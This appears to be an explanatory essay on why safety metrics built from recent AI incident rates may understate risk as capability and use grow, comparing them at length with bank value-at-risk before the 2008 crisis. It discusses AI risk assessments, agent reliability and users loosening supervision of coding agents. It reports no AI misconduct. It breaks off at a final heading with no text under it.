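# Do safety metrics built on recent incident rates understate risk as AI capability grows?

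## Why a record of the recent past can mislead

People who run hazardous systems often judge their safety by recent events. Insurers set premiums from past claims, banks estimate possible losses from recent prices, and AI developers count how often their models have caused harm in use. A risk estimate based on recent events is a trailing measure, and the period its data covers is its lookback window. Trailing measures are easy to produce and hard to dispute, because the events in them happened. But they are reliable only to the extent that the period ahead resembles the lookback window, and AI systems can change a good deal within a year.

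Suppose a company's AI model handled 12 million tasks over the past year and people reported 12 cases of harm. Its incident rate, the number of recorded harmful events divided by a measure of use, was one per million tasks. The company is about to release a stronger model and wants to know what to expect over the next year. If the same model kept doing the same work for the same customers, one per million would be a sensible guess, provided that people report most of the harm. That condition is doubtful even before the release, because 12 reports may represent 12 events or several hundred. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) points out that an incident database cannot measure risk without further data on how widespread the systems are and how often people report what goes wrong.

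Developers do cite track records like this one, meaning the history of a system or its predecessors in use, as evidence about what comes next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework that lists, among its evidence, past deployments with "no significant evidence of unexpected value alignment failures". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, makes this kind of argument carefully. Anthropic believes that its earlier models lacked the skill to hide harmful goals reliably across heavy use, so the absence of warning signs counted in favor of the process that had produced those models. Because the jump in capability to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases, Anthropic gave the argument less weight, though still some. That is surely the right direction, but it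 is hard to say how much less weight the argument should get.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a treaty that would restrict the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A period without incidents under the treaty would be weak evidence for relaxing it, because governments would have learned little about the risks of development without the restrictions.

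### Three factors in expected harm

It helps to split the company's problem into parts. Expected harm over a period is a product:

expected harm = number of uses × failures per use × harm per failure

Severity means harm per failure. Exposure means how much people use a system and how much it can affect, including the access and authority they give it. Exposure therefore enters the product twice, because more use creates more chances to fail and more access can make the same mistake more damaging. An incident rate covers only the middle factor, failures per use.

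Suppose an old model handles 10 million tasks a year, fails harmfully in ten tasks per million, and does $1,000 of damage each time. That makes 100 failures and $100,000 of harm a year. A new model fails half as often, in five tasks per million, but customers like it more and give it 30 million tasks a year. It causes 150 failures and $150,000 of harm. Total harm has risen by half even though the incident rate has halved and each failure does the same damage.

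Greater capability can raise or lower each factor. A more capable model is usually given more work, but its developer may restrict access to it, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview only to certain customers.

A stronger model should fail less often at the same tasks, but people tend to give it harder ones. The skills that help it complete tasks also help it get around restrictions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that take actions with tools. It scored whether an agent behaved the same way on repeated runs, coped with small changes in its conditions, and could tell when it was likely to fail. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but reliability in this sense barely improved. Newer models also don't always behave better than earlier ones. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 slightly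 behind the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of aligned behavior, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends.

Severity is the factor most likely to rise with capability, although a capable model may also notice its own mistake and undo it with little effort. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but judged its overall risk higher than that of previous models. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, relays the company's analogy for why this can happen. A careful, seasoned mountaineering guide can put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because the seasoned guide can take them on harder climbs.

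Many safety tests leave severity out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent reduced safety to a pass rate (the share of tests in which a model behaved acceptably) or a failure rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished degrees of harm. A pass rate also ignores how often the tested situation comes up. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9 percent of hateful requests and 2.2 percent of requests about self-harm, a ratio of just over two to one. Hateful requests are also more common in real conversations, and correcting for that raises the ratio to about six to one.

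Averages can also mislead, because the worst outcomes may be too rare to affect them much. Rabanser and colleagues compute risk as the chance that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the expected severity of the breach, but they leave the result out of their overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent could still score well.

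*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to insure AI agents, presents one index of incidents involving frontier AI and another of its use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100 percent a year and use by roughly 350 percent. Over those two years, incidents roughly quadrupled and use grew about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use, the middle factor, fell by about 80 percent. Even so, total harm would have stayed level only if the average incident had become a quarter as harmful.

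Trout and colleagues think that the worst incidents are getting worse. Their examples run from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025 and 2026. This does not prove that the average incident is getting worse, because more incidents will produce a worse worst case even if severity never changes. They also warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the indices combine very different things. Still, the pattern is the same as in the worked example, where the rate falls while the total grows.

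### How far a trailing average falls behind

Now suppose that risk is rising steadily. Let r be its present level, in expected harm per month, and let it double every d months. The level s months ago was r × 2^(−s/d). The average over a lookback window of w months is then

trailing average = r × (1 − 2^(−w/d)) / (w ln 2 / d)

where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Dividing the present level by this average gives the factor by which the trailing measure understates present risk:

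present level / trailing average = (w ln 2 / d) / (1 − 2^(−w/d))

With a twelve-month window and a six-month doubling time, the factor is 1.386 / 0.75, or about 1.85. Risk was a quarter of its present level a year ago and half six months ago, so the year's average is a little above half the present level. If nobody updates the figure for six months, risk doubles again and the factor reaches about 3.7. The company with the new model cares about the whole of next year, and that year's total risk is four times last year's, because each month carries four times the risk of the same month a year earlier.

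| Path of risk (twelve-month window) | Present level ÷ trailing average | Six months later, with the same old figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 4 months | 2.38 | 6.72 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 1.85 | 3.70 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 1.39 | 1.96 |
| Flat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halves every 6 months | 0.46 | 0.23 |

As the last two rows show, the trailing average is accurate when risk is flat and overstates risk when risk is falling. It understates risk only when risk is growing, so anyone who says that a safety record understates the danger has to argue that risk is growing.

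Whether a trailing average is too low or too high also depends on whether it tracks the number of incidents or the number per unit of use. In the indices of Trout and colleagues, the incident count doubled every year, so by the end it would have been about 1.4 times its average over the preceding twelve months, making that average too low. Incidents per unit of use fell by more than half each year. If that decline was smooth, the rate would have ended at about 65 percent of its trailing average, which would therefore have been too high.

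The usual reason for assuming that risk will grow is that AI capability is growing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures capability with a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Trout and colleagues put the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months and conclude that insurers cannot rely on past losses alone. If risk grew as fast as the horizon, the top row of the table would apply.

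But a model that can finish tasks twice as long does not necessarily do twice the harm, and the horizon itself is in dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures on the work that models do inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from the same week, add that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Naam's objection seriously weakens the four-month figure as a stand-in for risk. It weakens the general worry less, because slower growth still leaves the factor above 1, and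 use and access can grow even when capability does not.

If the incident rate doubles every six months, shortening the window from twelve months to three reduces the factor by which the average understates the current rate from 1.85 to 1.18. But a shorter window contains fewer incidents, which makes the estimate noisier. If incidents are independent, a count of 16 typically differs from its expected value by about 25 percent by chance, and a count of 4 by about 50 percent. Adding near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, provides more data, but this helps only if near misses and disasters share their causes.

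### Lag, blindness and feedback

Finance has the longest experience with such measures. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. A bank with records of the past 500 trading days can rank its daily losses from smallest to largest and take the 495th. If that loss was $10 million, the bank's one-day VaR at the 1 percent level is $10 million, and it should expect a larger loss, called an exceedance, on about one day in a hundred. VaR puts no limit on how large the loss can be on such a day.

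*Pro-Cyclicality of Traditional Risk Measurements* (Bräutigam, Dacorogna and Kratz, 2019) tests how well this method predicts. For 11 national stock indices from 1987 to 2018, it compares VaR computed each month from the past year with VaR over the following year. On average the later figure was only about 7 percent higher at the 1 percent level, but there were large errors in both directions. After quiet years the later figure could be more than three times the estimate, and after turbulent years it was well below it. Part of the reason is that turbulence comes in clusters and then fades. The rest comes from the method itself, because a weaker version of the pattern appeared in simulated returns whose true risk never changed. In those simulations a calm year is just luck, and the next year tends to look worse by comparison. *The Impact of the Choice of Risk and Dispersion Measure on Procyclicality*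 (Bräutigam and Kratz, 2020) found the effect with every risk measure it studied. An unusually low reading is therefore somewhat suspect even where nothing is growing. Where risk trends upward, there are no overestimates after turbulent years to offset the underestimates.

Economists call a risk measure procyclical when it is low in quiet times and high in crises. Many use the word in a stronger sense, for a measure that also amplifies these swings by leading people to add risk in quiet times and cut it in crises. A countercyclical rule requires more protection while risk is building and less in a crisis.

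The two senses of "procyclical" correspond to two different problems, lag and feedback. A measure lags when it covers the right kind of harm but that harm has become more frequent or more severe since the window opened. More recent data or an allowance for growth will reduce the lag. Feedback occurs when people take more risk because a reading is low, so the risk rises even if the reading was accurate at the time. For example, a bank takes larger positions because its VaR is low, or a company lets an agent work without review because nothing has gone wrong.

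The behavior of people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, hints at this. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarizes a study by Anthropic, experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, and the longest sessions now run past forty minutes. The same users also interrupt more often when something looks unusual, so they may have changed how they supervise without supervising less. The study tracks how behavior varies with experience and doesn't show that a low incident rate made anyone careless.

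The record may also have no entries for a new kind of harm, a problem that neither sense of "procyclical" covers. Incident logs from models that could not find unknown flaws in operating systems contain nothing about what happens when a model can. Shortening the window does not help, and multiplying a rate of zero by a growth factor still gives zero. Forward-looking tests can have the same gap. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as tests for risks that people already knew and understood, and only two as searches for wholly unforeseen ones.

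Lag, blindness and feedback can all affect the same measure at once, and people easily confuse them when they look back on bank VaR before 2008 or on the AI agent incidents of 2026. One way to tell lag from blindness is to imagine the same measure with perfectly fresh data. The problem was lag if the measure would then have shown the danger, and blindness if it would still have read zero. To test for feedback, one can imagine that nobody ever saw the reading and ask whether the danger would have grown anyway.

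## Bank value-at-risk before 2008

Large banks began to use VaR in the early 1990s, and by the 2000s it was their main measure of market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. Managers used it to limit what traders could hold. Regulators used it to decide how much capital a bank needed for its trading. Capital, or equity, is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Because banks recorded both VaR and trading results every day, researchers could later check how well the measure worked before and during the crisis.

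### Historical simulation

In historical simulation, a bank computes VaR from what its present positions would have lost on each day of the lookback window. It doesn't rank its actual past losses, because those came from positions it may since have sold. For example, a bank that ends the day with $200 million in shares and $300 million in corporate bonds works out what those holdings would have lost on each day of the window.

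1. Its staff collect the daily changes in share and bond prices over the past 750 trading days, or about three years.
2. They apply each day's changes to the present positions. If shares fell 3 percent on some day in the window while bonds rose 0.5 percent, the bank would have lost $6 million on the shares and made $1.5 million on the bonds, a net loss of $4.5 million.
3. They rank the 750 results and take the eighth-largest loss. Seven losses are larger, which is just under 1 percent of the days.

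If the eighth-largest loss is $10 million, that is the bank's one-day VaR at the 1 percent level. Bankers often call this a 99 percent VaR, because the loss should stay below it on 99 days out of 100. The staff repeat the calculation the next evening with the new positions.

A large bank does this for several thousand prices and rates at once. The method appeals to banks partly because they don't have to model how these move together. Each past day supplies a combination of moves that actually occurred.

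The weakness of ranking losses is that VaR doesn't depend on how far the largest losses exceed it. If markets crash tomorrow and the bank's positions lose $100 million on the day's price changes, the new loss goes to the top of the list, everything else moves down one place, and VaR becomes what used to be the seventh-largest loss, perhaps $10.5 million. A $1 billion loss would have the same effect on VaR.

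Historical simulation therefore adjusts slowly to a lasting change in the market. Suppose volatility, the typical size of price movements, doubles overnight and stays there, and daily results follow a normal distribution. An accurate VaR would double at once, but historical simulation starts from the old figure, which losses now exceed on about 12 percent of days instead of 1 percent. The table shows how much its VaR rises over 60 trading days, roughly a quarter of a year.

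| Lookback window | Rise in VaR after 60 trading days (100 percent needed) | Chance of an exceedance on the next day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 50 percent | 4 percent |
| Three years | 17 percent | 9 percent |
| Five years | 10 percent | 10 percent |

### The 1996 capital rule

In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, adopted the Market Risk Amendment. It allowed banks to compute the capital for their trading positions with their own VaR models. Youngman, in *Procyclicality and Value at Risk*, a Bank of Canada article from June 2009, gives the rule:

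required capital = 3 × the 10-day, 99 percent VaR, averaged over the past 60 trading days

Regulators let each bank choose its type of model but required at least one year of market data. If each day's result is independent of the last, typical losses grow with the square root of time, so the bank above, with a one-day VaR of $10 million, would have a 10-day VaR of about $32 million. Three times that is about $95 million.

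The factor of three was a margin for error, because extreme price movements are more common than the normal distribution implies and a bank cannot always sell a position within ten days. But because the multiple is fixed, when VaR halves in a quiet market, the required capital halves too, including the margin. The 60-day average smoothed out sudden jumps but added delay. While VaR is rising steadily, the average is about 30 trading days out of date.

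Youngman computed VaR by historical simulation for Canadian shares and for corporate bonds, using windows of one, three and five years to compare their effects. The charts run from the early 2000s to 2009. With the longer windows, VaR fell more slowly in the quiet years and rose less sharply in the crisis.

This makes choosing a window harder than it looks from the table. A one-year window reflects a new crisis sooner than a longer one does, but it also drops the last crisis sooner, so it gives lower risk estimates in the calm before the next one. Youngman suggests that a longer window, though less accurate at forecasting the near future, might make the financial system safer because banks would build up smaller positions in quiet times. A bank that wants the best estimate of tomorrow's loss may therefore prefer a different window from a regulator who wants to limit risk-taking.

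### Five banks before and during the crisis

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), a Federal Reserve study, provides the most direct evidence on how bank VaR performed. It uses confidential daily records from five large US banks, covering the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Three banks used standard historical simulation, a fourth adjusted it to respond more to recent volatility, and the fifth drew simulated price changes from a fitted distribution. The banks' data windows ran from one to five years and averaged about three. The market data were also about a month old on average, because some banks updated them only once a quarter.

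O'Brien and Szerszen split the records at June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to collapse. A perfect VaR at the 1 percent level would have equaled the loss that each bank actually exceeded on 1 percent of days. The table gives the exceedance rates and the ratio of each bank's average VaR to that loss, so a ratio of 1 would be accurate.

| Bank | Exceedances before June 2007 | Exceedances from June 2007 | VaR ÷ actual 1 percent loss, before | VaR ÷ actual 1 percent loss, after |
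| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 percent of days | 4.0 percent | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | 10.0 percent | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 3.4 percent | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.1 percent | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.7 percent | no figure | 0.53 |

Before the crisis, then, VaR was roughly twice as high as it needed to be, partly because of the accounting. The banks' trading results included fees, commissions and interest, which are nearly always positive, while VaR covered only losses on positions. The same income offset losses during the crisis, but VaR was still far too low.

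Average VaR about doubled from the first period to the second at all five banks. But the loss it was supposed to estimate grew at least fivefold at the four banks with figures for it in both periods, and almost sixtyfold at bank 2. Banks 2 and 4 also had a few enormous losses. Bank 2's worst loss exceeded that day's VaR by about 38 times the bank's average VaR, and bank 4's worst did so by about 26 times its average.

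The choice of method does not explain why these two banks did so much worse, because one of them used standard historical simulation, as did two of the three better banks. At all five banks, VaR changed more slowly than the size of daily trading results. During the crisis, cycles shorter than a quarter of a year accounted for at least 80 percent (after rounding) of the variation in the size of those results at each bank, but only 10 to 22 percent of the variation in VaR.

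Over the whole period, however, the exceedance rates at four of the five banks were statistically indistinguishable from the stated 1 percent. For example, a bank with 2 exceedances in 1,600 quiet days and 16 in 400 crisis days would have an overall rate of 0.9 percent, which looks slightly better than required, even though nearly all the exceedances came when the bank was least able to absorb losses.

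For this reason O'Brien and Szerszen also tested whether exceedances were independent of each other, as they should be if VaR adjusts as risk changes. They used one test for whether an exceedance makes another more likely the next day, and a second for the gaps between exceedances. Every bank failed over the full period. During the crisis alone, banks 1, 4 and 5 failed clearly and bank 3 was borderline. Bank 2 passed only because its exceedances were so frequent, on one day in ten, that they showed no further clustering.

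A supervisor who counted exceedances in May 2007 would have concluded that all these banks were being too careful. The count is itself a trailing measure, and it was as reassuring as the VaR figures it was meant to check. O'Brien and Szerszen describe an earlier warning, a 2002 study of six large US banks in which VaR was too high in normal times and exceedances were bunched in the weeks of turmoil after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

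The banks' VaR contained some information about risk, even though its level was wrong. Before the crisis, a higher VaR tended to come before a day with a larger gain or loss, and at the three better banks this remained true during the crisis.

### Measuring the pattern across markets

The results from five banks in one crisis could be a special case. Bräutigam and colleagues compared VaR in successive years for 11 stock indices. They divided the later year's VaR by the earlier year's, so a ratio above 1 means that the earlier figure was too low. To express the pattern as a single number, they correlated the logarithm of this ratio with volatility in the earlier year. If VaR's errors were unrelated to the state of the market, the correlation would be zero.

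At the 1 percent level, the correlation averaged −0.51 across the indices and was never weaker than −0.46, meaning that VaR tended to understate the later year's risk more when the earlier year was quieter. In simulations with constant risk and frequent extreme values, the correlation was −0.29. Three-year windows gave much the same results as one-year windows.

The errors were asymmetrical. In the US index, whenever volatility had been close to twice its average or higher, VaR was lower the following year. After calm years, VaR sometimes rose and sometimes fell further. A very high reading was therefore a fairly dependable sign that risk would fall, but a low reading did not indicate which way risk would move.

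### What a faster model gains and costs

If slowness was the problem, a faster model should help. The standard candidate is GARCH, a family of models in which each day's result immediately changes the forecast for the next day:

tomorrow's variance = ω + α × (today's return)² + β × today's variance

Variance is the square of volatility, and ω, α and β are constants that the modeler fits to past data. The formula reacts to the size of a loss, which historical simulation ignores once the loss is at the top of the ranking. For the US stock index, Bräutigam and colleagues estimated α at 0.099 and β at 0.888. At those values, a single loss of five times normal volatility multiplies the next day's forecast variance by about 3.4, which raises forecast volatility and VaR by 84 percent. In historical simulation, the same loss would have moved VaR up by one place in the ranking.

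O'Brien and Szerszen recalculated VaR at their five banks using a GARCH model based on the past two years of trading results. Before the crisis, losses exceeded this VaR on 0.7 to 1.1 percent of days, close to the intended 1 percent. During the crisis they exceeded it on 2.4 to 3.4 percent of days, which is still too high, but four of the five banks no longer showed significant clustering. Most of the improvement was at the two worst banks, where exceedances fell from 10.0 to 3.4 percent of days and from 5.1 to 2.4 percent. At bank 5, GARCH did slightly worse than the bank's own VaR.

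Shortening the historical simulation window from two years to one, using the same trading results, made the exceedance rates only modestly more accurate and did not reduce the clustering.

GARCH reacts quickly to large losses, but it also overshoots. If the market returns to normal right after the five-fold loss in the example, the GARCH forecast stays too high, taking about six trading days to lose half of its excess variance. Such overshooting was common in the crisis. At all five banks, high GARCH forecasts tended to be too high, and at banks 2 and 4, which had the largest one-day losses, the forecasts had almost no relation to the size of the next day's result. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried versions that allow for more frequent extreme losses, which did somewhat better at the other three banks but worse at banks 2 and 4.

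GARCH in this form also uses the bank's total trading result, so a manager cannot tell from it which positions the risk comes from. Modeling thousands of individual prices and their changing relationships is much harder.

A more accurate measure of current risk can also be more procyclical than one that is slower to respond, and this drawback would matter more to a regulator. Before the crisis, GARCH VaR was on average around half of what the banks themselves reported. During the crisis it rose to four times its earlier level at banks 1 and 3, 13 times at bank 4 and 25 times at bank 2. If the capital rule had used these figures, banks could have held less capital in the quiet years, but would then have had to find several times as much in the middle of a panic.

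### How a low reading raises leverage

VaR may be slow to reflect changes in risk. Banks also used it to decide how much to hold, so it affected the risk it was meant to measure.

Leverage is the ratio of a bank's assets to its equity. A bank with $200 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity has leverage of 20 and has borrowed the other $190 billion. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, consider a bank that always keeps its equity equal to its VaR, so that its chance of failure stays constant. If v is VaR per dollar of assets, then

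equity = v × assets, and so leverage = assets ÷ equity = 1 ÷ v

With v at 5 percent, leverage is 20. If markets calm down and v falls to 4 percent, leverage rises to 25. The bank can then borrow another $50 billion to buy assets without raising its measured risk relative to equity or breaking a limit. If v then rises to 8 percent, leverage has to fall to 12.5, and the bank must sell $125 billion of assets, half of what it owns, even before any losses reduce its equity. The percentage changes in assets are the same if the bank keeps VaR at some other fixed share of equity.

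Adrian and Shin checked the rule against the accounts of five US investment banks (Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley) and three US commercial banks (Citibank, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase). From 2001 to early 2007, VaR per dollar of assets barely changed. During the crisis it rose by more than five times its earlier standard deviation. Leverage rose slowly until Bear Stearns got into trouble in March 2008, then fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of that year. VaR divided by equity hardly changed throughout, as the rule predicts.

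The detailed data fit the rule less closely. If banks followed it exactly, a 1 percent fall in VaR per dollar of assets would go with a 1 percent rise in leverage. Across the five investment banks in the group, the estimated rise was between 0.38 and 0.48 percent. During the crisis, however, the average across all eight institutions did move almost one for one. The evidence that banks cut leverage when VaR rose is therefore stronger than the evidence that they added leverage because VaR was low.

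It also does not establish that VaR was the cause. In Adrian and Shin's own theory, creditors limit how much a bank can borrow. A bank with heavy debt is tempted to gamble because its creditors would bear much of the loss, so they lend only as much as they can without giving it a reason to gamble. Under fairly general assumptions, this also keeps the bank's chance of default constant, and leverage rises and falls just as it would under the VaR rule. Banks might therefore have behaved in much the same way even if nobody had computed VaR. The timing is consistent with this, because leverage fell steeply in late 2008 and VaR did not peak until June 2009.

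*Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2012) plots two-year changes in Barclays' total assets between 1992 and 2010 against changes in its risk-weighted assets, which count each asset in proportion to its measured risk. Total assets changed by hundreds of billions of pounds, while risk-weighted assets barely changed. The paper interprets this to mean that measured risk per pound fell as the balance sheet grew during the boom, although a bank could in principle produce the same pattern by buying only very safe assets.

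That paper's main contribution is a model in which volatility and leverage determine each other. Banks in the model buy as much as a VaR limit allows, and other investors buy more only when prices fall. When good news raises prices, the banks' equity grows, the limit allows them to hold more, and their purchases raise prices again. Bad news sets off the same sequence in reverse.

The effect on volatility depends on how much equity the banks have. When they have plenty, their trading absorbs shocks, and prices move less than they would from the news alone. After losses have used up much of the equity, banks have to sell as prices fall, which makes prices move more. If banks have almost no equity left, they are too small to affect volatility either way. Leverage is inversely proportional to volatility in the model, so it is high when markets are calm and the banks look strong. In a version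 with many assets, the prices of unrelated assets start to fall together once banks run short of equity, because the same banks are selling all of them, so diversification fails when banks most need it.

The banks in this model know the true current volatility, with no lookback window or delay. The feedback still arises, so fresher data would not have removed it.

### The volatility paradox

Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov gave the name "volatility paradox" to the idea that low volatility can make a financial crisis more likely. *The Volatility Paradox* (Bookstaber, 2011) explains it without equations. If volatility falls by a third, an investor can take one and a half times the leverage for the same measured risk. Investors who have borrowed heavily and are eager for assets will buy anything that gets slightly cheaper, so prices move very little. Volatility then falls further, which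 seems to justify still more leverage.

Bookstaber adds that low volatility usually predicts low volatility in the near future, because the eager buyers will probably still be there next week. A trailing measure can therefore be right for years, but it fails when the buyers disappear, and by then they have large debts.

One could tell this story about almost any crisis in hindsight. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested it statistically with stock prices from 60 countries, two of them going back to 1800, and a record of 259 banking crises. They computed each year's volatility from monthly returns and compared it with a trend, because "normal" volatility has changed a good deal over two centuries. They estimated the trend from past data only, as an observer at the time could have done. They also used returns ending mid-year, to reduce the chance that a crisis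 already under way would affect the figure.

Long periods of below-trend volatility predicted banking crises, most strongly when they had lasted five years, but the level of volatility did not. After five years, volatility 1 percent further below trend went with a 1.01 percent increase in the probability of a crisis. The prediction also held up on data not used to fit the model. There was only weak evidence that high volatility predicted crises.

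Shorter records show what happened in between. In 37 countries with credit data from the 1960s onward, lending grew excessively after long calm periods. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s onward, financial firms' leverage also rose, even after allowing for the growth in lending.

A third factor might still be responsible, such as easy credit that calms markets while bad loans build up. But the study is strong evidence that calm tends to come before trouble. It is much weaker evidence against VaR itself, because most of the two centuries it covers had passed before any bank used VaR. Bankers evidently take more risk in quiet times even without a formula. The link between calm and later trouble grew stronger over time, and the study's explanation is the growing importance of stock markets.

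The study also suggests that the number of quiet years in a row is a useful warning sign, even though the volatility figure for a single quiet year gives little warning.

### Did VaR make banks sell together?

Another criticism of VaR is that it can make the market more dangerous when many banks use it at once. Under this herding hypothesis, falling prices raise VaR at every bank, which puts traders over their limits. The banks then all sell to reduce their own risk, pushing prices down further. Youngman thinks banks are unlikely to react so mechanically, at least in the short run, but sees some evidence of the process in the crisis.

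Some commentators had already made this argument in 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly went bankrupt. Banks had been able to base their capital on VaR only since the end of 1997, and these commentators blamed the new rule for the turmoil. Jorion rejected this in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*. After reviewing earlier research, Jorion concluded that financial innovations tend to reduce volatility but get blamed for increasing it. A news report on the paper, *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002), quotes Jorion as seeing "no evidence" that risk management based on VaR destabilizes the financial system. The capital rule uses a 60-day average, which keeps required capital from jumping when VaR does, and this is one reason to doubt that the rule caused the turmoil.

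Jorion returned to the question in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, using data on banks' trading revenues. If banks were copying each other, their revenues should have moved together, but Jorion found low correlations and no sign that revenues had become more volatile after 1998. The work was presented in 2004, so it could not cover the most important crisis, that of 2008.

O'Brien and Szerszen's records cover the crisis, and they support Jorion more than one might expect. The daily trading results of their five banks remained only loosely related during the crisis, with correlations from about zero to 0.45. Correlations between the banks' VaR figures, however, rose from a range of −0.11 to 0.71 before June 2007 to a range of 0.58 to 0.82. The VaR figures moved together because all of them were climbing slowly, over months, toward a level that the market had reached long before, not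 because the banks were herding. O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that such gradual increases could have produced the strong feedback that the theories describe.

Their objection is a strong argument against the idea that VaR set off a sudden rush to sell. It is a weaker argument against a slower version, in which years of low readings let banks build up large positions and months of rising readings then made them cut back. Adrian and Shin saw a similar delay in the eight institutions they studied and still concluded that banks had amplified the downturn. Given the evidence from both sides, the slower version seems more likely, with pressure from creditors causing at least part of the cutbacks.

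The risk manager Aaron Brown raises a different difficulty in *Red-Blooded Risk*. Forward-looking measures of risk were also low in 2006, which complicates the common explanation that banks underestimated risk because their measures looked backward. One such measure is the VIX, an index of what traders charge to insure against stock market losses, which depends on expectations rather than a window of past prices. Adrian and Shin's data support Brown's point. Implied volatility, the volatility that traders expect, as inferred from the prices of options on the banks' shares, also stayed within a narrow band until early 2007.

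Brown's point means that lag cannot explain why VaR was low in 2006, because a measure using fully up-to-date data would have been low too. Markets were calm, and if the volatility paradox is right, this was partly because so many investors had borrowed to buy assets. Lag became a serious problem only after the crisis began. Implied volatility peaked in December 2008, about six months before the banks' VaR per dollar of assets did.

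The conventional remedy is to apply the market moves of an older crisis to today's positions, a method regulators later adopted as stressed VaR. Brown notes that this is, ironically, even more backward-looking. It keeps a few quiet years from lowering the figure, but it cannot account for positions left out of the calculation, such as the mortgage holdings behind the losses at UBS.

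## UBS and the mortgage positions its risk reports left out

UBS, the largest Swiss bank, lost more on US mortgages than most of its competitors. In 2007 and the first half of 2008, it cut the recorded value of its assets by about $42.8 billion. About half of that write-down, $21.7 billion, came from super senior tranches of collateralized debt obligations. UBS held about $50 billion of these tranches when the crisis began, and they were missing from its key internal risk reports. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of the regulator's investigation, concludes that until August 2007 UBS did not know how much US mortgage risk it had taken on, or what kind.

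### What a super senior tranche was

A bank can buy several thousand mortgages, pool them and sell claims on the pool. These claims, called tranches, differ in the order in which they lose money. If borrowers stop paying, the junior tranche absorbs the losses until nothing is left of it. The middle tranche comes next, and the senior tranche loses money only after both are gone. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, can pool tranches from many mortgage pools and divide the new pool into tranches again. The CDO's super senior tranche took losses only after all its other tranches, including those with the top rating, AAA. Investors thought it almost free of risk, so it paid very little interest. Many of the underlying mortgages were subprime, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records.

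*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two bonds to explain how risky loans can yield a safe tranche. Each bond should repay $1 but has a 10 percent chance of repaying nothing. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so the senior tranche loses only if both bonds default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the bonds always default together, the chance is 10 percent, and the senior tranche is as risky as either bond.

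An agency rating a corporate bond has to estimate the chance that one company will fail, but for a senior tranche it also has to estimate the chance that many loans will fail together. A nationwide fall in house prices can greatly increase that chance. Pooling tranches and dividing them again magnifies any error in the estimates. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each, combined the middle tranches of all 40 into a second pool, and divided that pool into tranches. They then varied the chance that a bond would default within five years.

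| Chance of default for each bond | Rating of the second pool's middle tranche | Rating of its top tranche |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent (original estimate) | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5 percent | BBB range | AAA |
| 10 percent | below the rating scale | AAA |
| 12.5 percent | below the rating scale | B range (junk) |

In the simulation, the top tranche keeps its AAA rating while the risk of the bonds doubles, then falls to junk when that risk rises by another 2.5 percentage points. The numbers do not describe actual mortgages, and the simulation treats defaults in different pools as independent, which makes the top tranche look safer than one built on mortgages from a single country would be.

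Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, compares owning a super senior tranche to selling options that pay out only after a large fall in the market. The seller collects a small, steady income and has no losses until the fall comes. While house prices rose, the tranches' prices hardly moved, so their price history gave no indication of how they would behave in a crash.

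### How $50 billion dropped out of the reports

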